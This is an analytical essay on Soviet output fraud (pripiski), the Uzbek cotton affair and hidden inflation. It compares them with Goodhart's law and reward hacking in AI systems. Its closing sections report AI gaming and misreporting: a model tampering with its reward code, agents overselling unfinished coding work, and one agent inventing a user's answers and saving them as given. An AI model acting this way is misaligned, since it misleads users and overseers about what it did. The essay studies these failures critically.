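Harrison's party cases come in three waves, in 1943–44, 1947–52 and 1957–61, with almost none in between. The waves seem to reflect more fraud, not just more investigation. Harrison argues that a crackdown should bring in many small cases that investigators would normally ignore, so the average loss should fall as the number of cases rises. Instead, each extra case in a year was associated with an average loss about 12 percent higher. The party control commission also apologised in 1961 for having paid too little attention to warnings about pripiski in agriculture,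 so it does not seem to have been cracking down when the last wave began.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against equal cheating. The files contain fewer than five proven cases a year on average. Harrison also dates each case by when the fraud happened, and the biggest peak is 1960, the year investigators had most reason to examine once the Ryazan scandal became public in January 1961. They may have pursued the largest frauds first, which would make the number of cases and their average size rise together.

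In the encyclopedia entry, Harrison says Shenfield was "on the right track". The waves support Shenfield's view that cheating varied, but they don't show that plan tension was the cause. Gorlizki gives separate evidence for the last wave, noting that pressure to over-report increased under leaders like Khrushchev who wanted extraordinary results in record time. The case is weaker for the first two waves, and Harrison's own explanation relies more on managers copying one another.

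Harrison concludes that pripiski probably did not bias long-run growth rates much, because small frauds went on all the time, output borrowed from next month had to be subtracted from next month's report, and investigators ordered corrections when they found large frauds. The figures for particular years may still be wrong by unknown amounts. Published meat production for 1960 and 1961 was slightly below the 1959 figure, which Harrison takes as a sign that corrections for fraud reached the national statistics. But Soviet statisticians never revised published data, so the apparent fall could also mean that the 1959 figure stayed inflated and only the later ones were accurate.

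### The Uzbek cotton affair

There is no comparable set of cases after 1962. The best-known later fraud was in Uzbekistan, the Central Asian republic that grew more than 60 percent of Soviet cotton. Sharaf Rashidov led its Communist Party from 1959 to 1983, and in the late 1970s Moscow demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year. The historian Riccardo Cucciolla, writing in *Hoover Digest* (2018), says that this target seemed physically impossible to meet but that the political survival of the republic's leaders depended on it.

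The United Nations University's *The technical system of cotton monoculture* explains how the fraud worked. The state paid for raw cotton by weight, before mills separated the fibre from the seed. Procurement stations issued invoices for cotton that did not exist and understated how much of the weight was water or stones. The mills then had to hide the shortage of fibre. Moscow paid for the missing cotton, and some of the money went into a fund for bribes. Reported harvests kept growing while the output of fabric fell.

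After Rashidov died in 1983, his successor as party leader, Inamzhon Usmankhodzhaev, promised at the grave to fulfil Rashidov's pledge of six million tons of cotton. Usmankhodzhaev then ordered the head of the republic's government to add 240,000 tons to the total, according to *Up Against the "Mafia"* (Loshak, 1988), a newspaper profile of the chief investigator. Loshak puts the year's invented cotton at nearly a million tons.

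Estimates for a typical year vary widely. Cucciolla (2017), in *Legitimation through Self-Victimization*, gives 270,000 to 340,000 tons a year, while the *Hoover Digest* article gives half a million. The United Nations University chapter reports the investigators' figure of 4.5 million tons for 1978–83, or 750,000 a year. That is about an eighth of the six-million-ton target, while Cucciolla's range is roughly a twentieth.

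The estimates may disagree partly because one counts raw cotton and the other counts fibre. A ton of raw cotton yielded about a third of a ton of fibre, so 750,000 tons of raw cotton would have produced around 240,000 tons of fibre, not far from the lower range. Both estimates come with a total loss of about 4 billion rubles, or roughly 900 rubles a ton for the investigators' figure and 1,500 to 1,850 for the lower one, which also suggests that they count different things. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have settled the matter from the original delivery records. Cucciolla's 2017 article takes the tonnage and the cost from earlier histories, although Cucciolla works extensively in Russian and Uzbek archives, most recently for *The Last Purge* (2026), a book on the affair.

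Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, who led the investigation, were popular heroes until 1989, when a deputy prosecutor general accused them of extracting confessions, including by torture. Islam Karimov, who became Uzbekistan's leader that year, began to present the affair as Moscow's persecution of the Uzbek people. Cucciolla describes a commission that reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to clear almost 3,500 prisoners.

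Pasilov (2023), in *"Cotton case" in Uzbekistan*, concludes from interviews with people connected to the case that senior and middle managers deliberately reported false harvests, both for medals and for money. Pasilov also found false reporting on a smaller scale in Uzbek archives from the late 1940s and early 1950s. He rejects the view, now held by many historians in Uzbekistan, that Moscow fabricated the case. The allegations of torture are a good reason to distrust confessions about who bribed whom, but they don't explain why fibre was missing.

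The purge was far larger than anything in Harrison's files. The Hoover Institution article counts 58,000 officials involved and 20,000 facing criminal charges. Not all of them had falsified cotton reports, because only part of the corruption that investigators uncovered was related to cotton, according to Cucciolla's thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017).

Uzbekistan's official cotton harvest fell suddenly in 1984, after the investigation began. Steady falsification can leave growth rates nearly accurate for years but distort the rate for the year in which it stops. If 750,000 invented tons disappear from a reported harvest of six million, output appears to fall by 12.5 percent even though farmers picked as much as before. The end of the fraud may not explain the whole drop in 1984, because the state also began to take quality into account when paying for cotton that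 year.

### Hidden inflation and Soviet growth

In February 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin published "The Crafty Figure" in the literary magazine *Novyi mir*. According to official statistics, Soviet national income had grown almost ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8 percent a year. Khanin and Selyunin estimated that it had grown six- or sevenfold, or a little over 3 percent a year.

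Pripiski cannot account for a gap this large. For them to do so, if the 1928 figure was accurate, invented goods would have to make up more than 90 percent of reported national income in 1985. If managers had reported output accurately in 1928 and overstated it by 5 percent in 1985, they would have inflated average annual growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Much of the gap came from hidden inflation, meaning price increases that statisticians counted as growth in output. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 coats at 50 rubles each, then changes the buttons and sells 1,000 "new" coats at 60 rubles. If the statistical office attributes the higher price to better quality, recorded output grows by 20 percent. All the coats exist, and the factory may have followed the rules. In a later article, *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*, Khanin again criticised the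 statistical office for using inflated values that concealed rising wholesale and retail prices.

Khanin's estimates of Soviet growth are close to those the CIA calculated separately. For 1950–87 the CIA put growth in national product at 3.8 percent a year, and Khanin reached the same rate for a narrower measure that leaves out most services. This agreement makes it more likely that both had removed most of the hidden inflation, but it is weaker evidence about pripiski. Economists could avoid misleading prices by counting physical quantities such as tons of steel or cotton, but those quantities came from the same enterprises' reports, where output a manager had invented looked the same as real output.

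## Whether pripiski is a case of Goodhart's law, and how it compares with AI systems

The argument for calling pripiski a case of Goodhart's law has three premises:

1. Planners used reported plan fulfilment as a proxy for useful output, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal.
2. Managers' pay and careers depended on the report.
3. Because of those rewards, the report tracked useful output less well than it otherwise would have.

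Moscow almost certainly relied on the reports, and managers almost certainly lost their bonuses below 100 percent of plan. It is harder to show that the rewards made the reports less informative, because no comparable reports exist from Soviet managers who had nothing to gain from what they reported.

If every enterprise exaggerated by the same percentage, a planner could allow for it. Reports lose information when enterprises exaggerate by different amounts, and the bonus threshold gave managers a reason to do that. If three factories reach 88, 95 and 101 percent of plan, and the two that fell short both report 100, the planner cannot tell which of them did worse, or that either missed the plan.

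Something similar happened with Ryazan and Tula in 1959. Ryazan's real meat output rose by roughly a quarter, while Tula reported selling the state about a third more meat than the year before. If Tula's figure was accurate, Tula probably did better than Ryazan, but the two reports showed Ryazan far ahead.

### Whether a lie counts

On one view, pripiski is ordinary fraud, and Goodhart's law adds nothing to the explanation. The kind of relationship Goodhart described can break down even when every figure is accurate, whereas a manager who invents output reports a false number without changing any such relationship.

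That is a fair reading of Goodhart's 1975 paper, but a closely related principle, Campbell's law, covers false reports directly. The American social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A teacher who changes exam marks is as good an example of this as one who teaches only what is on the exam.

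Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, also define the law broadly enough to include lies. For them, a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four types:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a ministry that promotes the directors with the best monthly figures will promote some who were merely lucky with deliveries.
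- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Higher meat deliveries normally meant that farms were producing more, but a province trying to deliver three annual plans might slaughter the animals it needed for later years.
- Causal: the person who relies on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. If a school tries to improve learning by altering its own test scores, the scores rise but the students learn nothing more.
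- Adversarial: someone else, with different goals, causes the collapse.

Pripiski belongs to the adversarial type, and specifically to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In a cobra effect, an authority adds a reward for a measure to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds an unintended way to raise the measure. The Soviet state wanted real output but paid for reported output, so a manager could earn the same bonus by reporting made-up output as by producing more.

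Pripiski is a case of Goodhart's law in the broad modern sense, though not in Goodhart's own. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The objection also matters in practice. When mills roll sheet too thick, planners can try measuring area instead of weight. That will not stop a manager who invents figures, because he can invent square metres as easily as tons. To catch him, planners would need someone to count the sheets.

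Some AI researchers use a narrower definition. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on systems that learn from numerical rewards, uses "Goodharting" only for cases where pursuing a proxy improves results at first and then makes them worse. Ordinary pripiski may not qualify, because in the cost model given earlier, a higher quota increased real output as well as false output. Ryazan fits better because its original plan was achievable, while the much larger pledge did the farms lasting damage.

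### Breaking the rules or only defeating their purpose

AI researchers use a related term, specification gaming, for behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a task but defeats its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

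Soviet mills that rolled heavy sheet to meet a plan in tons did much the same thing. A false receipt is harder to classify because it broke the law as well as defeating its purpose. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on what the specification is. A false receipt did not satisfy the plan, which legally required real goods, but it did satisfy the bonus rule, which required only a number in a report. The examples that AI researchers use do not settle the question. As an everyday example of specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues describe a student who copies another student's homework, which most schools forbid.

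The methods that Ryazan officials used in 1959 ranged from mostly legal to plainly criminal:

| Method | Tons | Within the rules? | Real meat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying meat elsewhere | 39,500 | Largely | Yes, but other producers' meat |
| Counting cattle left on farms | 31,200 | Up to a limit | Partly, and not yet delivered |
| False receipts | at least 16,800 | No | None, or the same meat counted again |

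The purchases are the clearest case of specification gaming because they counted toward the pledge but added nothing to the country's food supply. They made up about 45 percent of the 87,500 tons in the table. If the first 10,000 tons of cattle, the original official limit, were also legitimate, methods that the rules allowed may account for 57 percent of the gap.

It is not entirely clear, however, whether the purchases were legal. In sorting the cases in the party control files, Harrison defines double counting as the resale of goods that the seller had "illegally bought back" from state stocks or the population.

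False receipts have more in common with reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the process that produces its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system could do this by altering the reward function, usually a computer program that calculates the reward, or by giving that program false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and it stops driving.

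A false receipt resembles the faulty GPS signal because the bonus rule stayed the same and officials applied it to false information. The Chelyabinsk city executive came closer to altering the reward function when it lowered its own construction plan and still collected a bonus.

Researchers disagree on whether reward tampering is a kind of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues include it. Everitt and colleagues generally separate the two, but they class false information as a variety of gaming, so a false receipt could count as specification gaming under either scheme. It still seems more useful to distinguish false receipts from the meat purchases. Planners could have stopped the purchases from counting by rewriting the rules, but the rules already prohibited false receipts and the problem was enforcement.

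*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that one kind of cheating can lead to another. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Early tasks rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished, which is close to falsifying a plan report. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to do so. A model not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

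The set-up was artificial, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Ryazan's officials may also have moved from smaller frauds to larger ones, since some testified that cheating on milk was widespread before the meat pledge. Nobody seems to have tested whether small frauds made Soviet managers more likely to attempt large ones.

### Soviet examples in AI writing

Writers on AI who mention Soviet industry mostly use it to illustrate badly chosen targets. Their usual examples are the nail factory and machinery that factories made too heavy because planners measured output by weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the nail story, without placing it in the Soviet Union, and rightly calls it apocryphal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates the gaming of proxies with school tests and with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial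 officials paid a reward for each rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats live.

None of these works discusses pripiski by name, and writers on AI seem to have overlooked it. At least one online discussion of Goodhart's law mentions false reports, but it assumes that severe punishment deterred Soviet factories from faking the weight of their machinery, although most of the managers whom the party caught got off lightly.

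Some people apply the vocabulary of AI to the Soviet state as a whole. They point to the 1937 World's Fair in Paris, where the Soviet and Nazi governments built imposing pavilions opposite each other and Britain put up a plain white box. They argue that the dictatorships were "reward hacking" (a term that overlaps heavily with specification gaming) because they pursued a proxy, an impressive pavilion, and neglected the objective, a productive economy.

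Others reply that this stretches the term "reward hacking". A standard case is an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling the same few targets instead of finishing the race. Anyone watching can identify the agent, the score and the trick. It is unclear who gave out the reward at the World's Fair, or whether the dictatorships received much of it. The Soviet government may also have wanted to inspire foreign workers, in which case an impressive pavilion was part of the objective.

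The critics seem to be right about the World's Fair, but pripiski easily meets their standard. The agent is the manager, the score is the percentage of plan, and the trick is a false entry. Pripiski also fits a formal definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. Reported output is hackable by this definition, because a manager who makes 90 tons and reports 100 scores higher than one who makes 95 and reports 95.

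### Overselling by coding agents

The closest AI counterpart to pripiski is overselling, in which an AI system makes a false or inflated claim about how well it did a task. The best evidence on how often this happens is about coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user.

Transluce's August 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The transcripts contain both what the agent told the user and the output of the tests and commands it ran, so readers can often check the agent's claims against that output.

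The AI model Claude Opus 5 judged each session using a detailed rubric. A session counted as overselling if a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was materially better, more complete or better tested than the evidence supported, and the agent could have reported accurately. Researchers tested the rubric on 100 random sessions and revised it by hand. Cases were labelled "severe" if they were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The researchers had a second model argue against every "severe" verdict to guard against false alarms.

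| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of about 2 percent covers only severe cases in the public collection. Overselling of any kind was six times as common there as in Transluce's own sessions, so the rate seems to depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what. The study is also weak evidence about the models of December 2026, because nearly four in five of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6 and the newest model with a separate figure was Opus 4.7.

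One of the severe cases closely resembles a false receipt, such as a storage certificate for nonexistent potatoes. A user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back with empty answers. The agent invented answers, saved them in the file as if the user had given them, and presented a summary of the decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up.

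Researchers can also count minor cases in transcripts, which is impossible for pripiski because most small frauds never reached the archives. SWE-chat had about 18 minor cases of overselling for each severe one, while Transluce's own sessions had more than 50. It is therefore probably a coincidence that the SWE-chat ratio is close to the 17 to 1 that Harrison borrowed from surveys of scientists.

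Transluce started from Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt attributes AIs' overselling to "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to try to look successful, even at the expense of other aims. For example, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report.

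Greenblatt suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders reward work that looks complete, a model can learn to leave out the difficult parts and not report the omission. Soviet bonuses created a similar problem, because the people who paid them could not easily check the reports.

Greenblatt based this account mostly on personal experience using Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for tasks near the limit of what they could do. Greenblatt said that such use probably makes the problem more common and more visible, and estimated a chance of about 70 percent that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

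### What managers knew and what models intend

Soviet managers knew they were lying, and some tried hard to silence people who said so. They also knew they risked prison, though the risk was small. Coding agents face no comparable risk, and they receive no bonus when a user believes them. If Greenblatt is right, they oversell because training rewarded it.

The models' intent is disputed. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent, and suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning. When Greenblatt asks a model whether it followed all its instructions, it typically answers at once that it did not. A Soviet manager would more likely have organised a denial. But Greenblatt points out that the quick admission may also mean the model knew, at some level, that the work was unfinished.

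Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that many cases from 2026 look "deliberate and premeditated". Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which models wrote out a rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes. These rationales are good evidence of planning, but weaker evidence that the models knew they were doing something wrong, because the models often described the trick as legitimate problem-solving. Much of Rogero's evidence also concerns cheating on tests, which is different from giving a user a false report.

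Telling a model not to cheat may make little difference. In a 2025 test that Rogero reproduces, the evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions and in 70 percent with instructions not to do it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside adversarial effects because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. Researchers can no longer safely assume that models are too weak to do this, whether or not the manipulation is conscious in any human sense.

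Many Soviet managers also had superiors who joined in the deception or preferred not to know about it, whereas the user of a coding agent usually wants to know whether the tests passed. An AI developer may have more mixed motives, since it benefits when its models look trustworthy. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well-behaved than Anthropic's published assessments had suggested, and lists commercial incentives as one of several possible reasons. AI reviewers sometimes accept exaggerated claims too, but Greenblatt attributes this partly to gullibility, while Larionov's allies in Ryazan knew what they were covering up.
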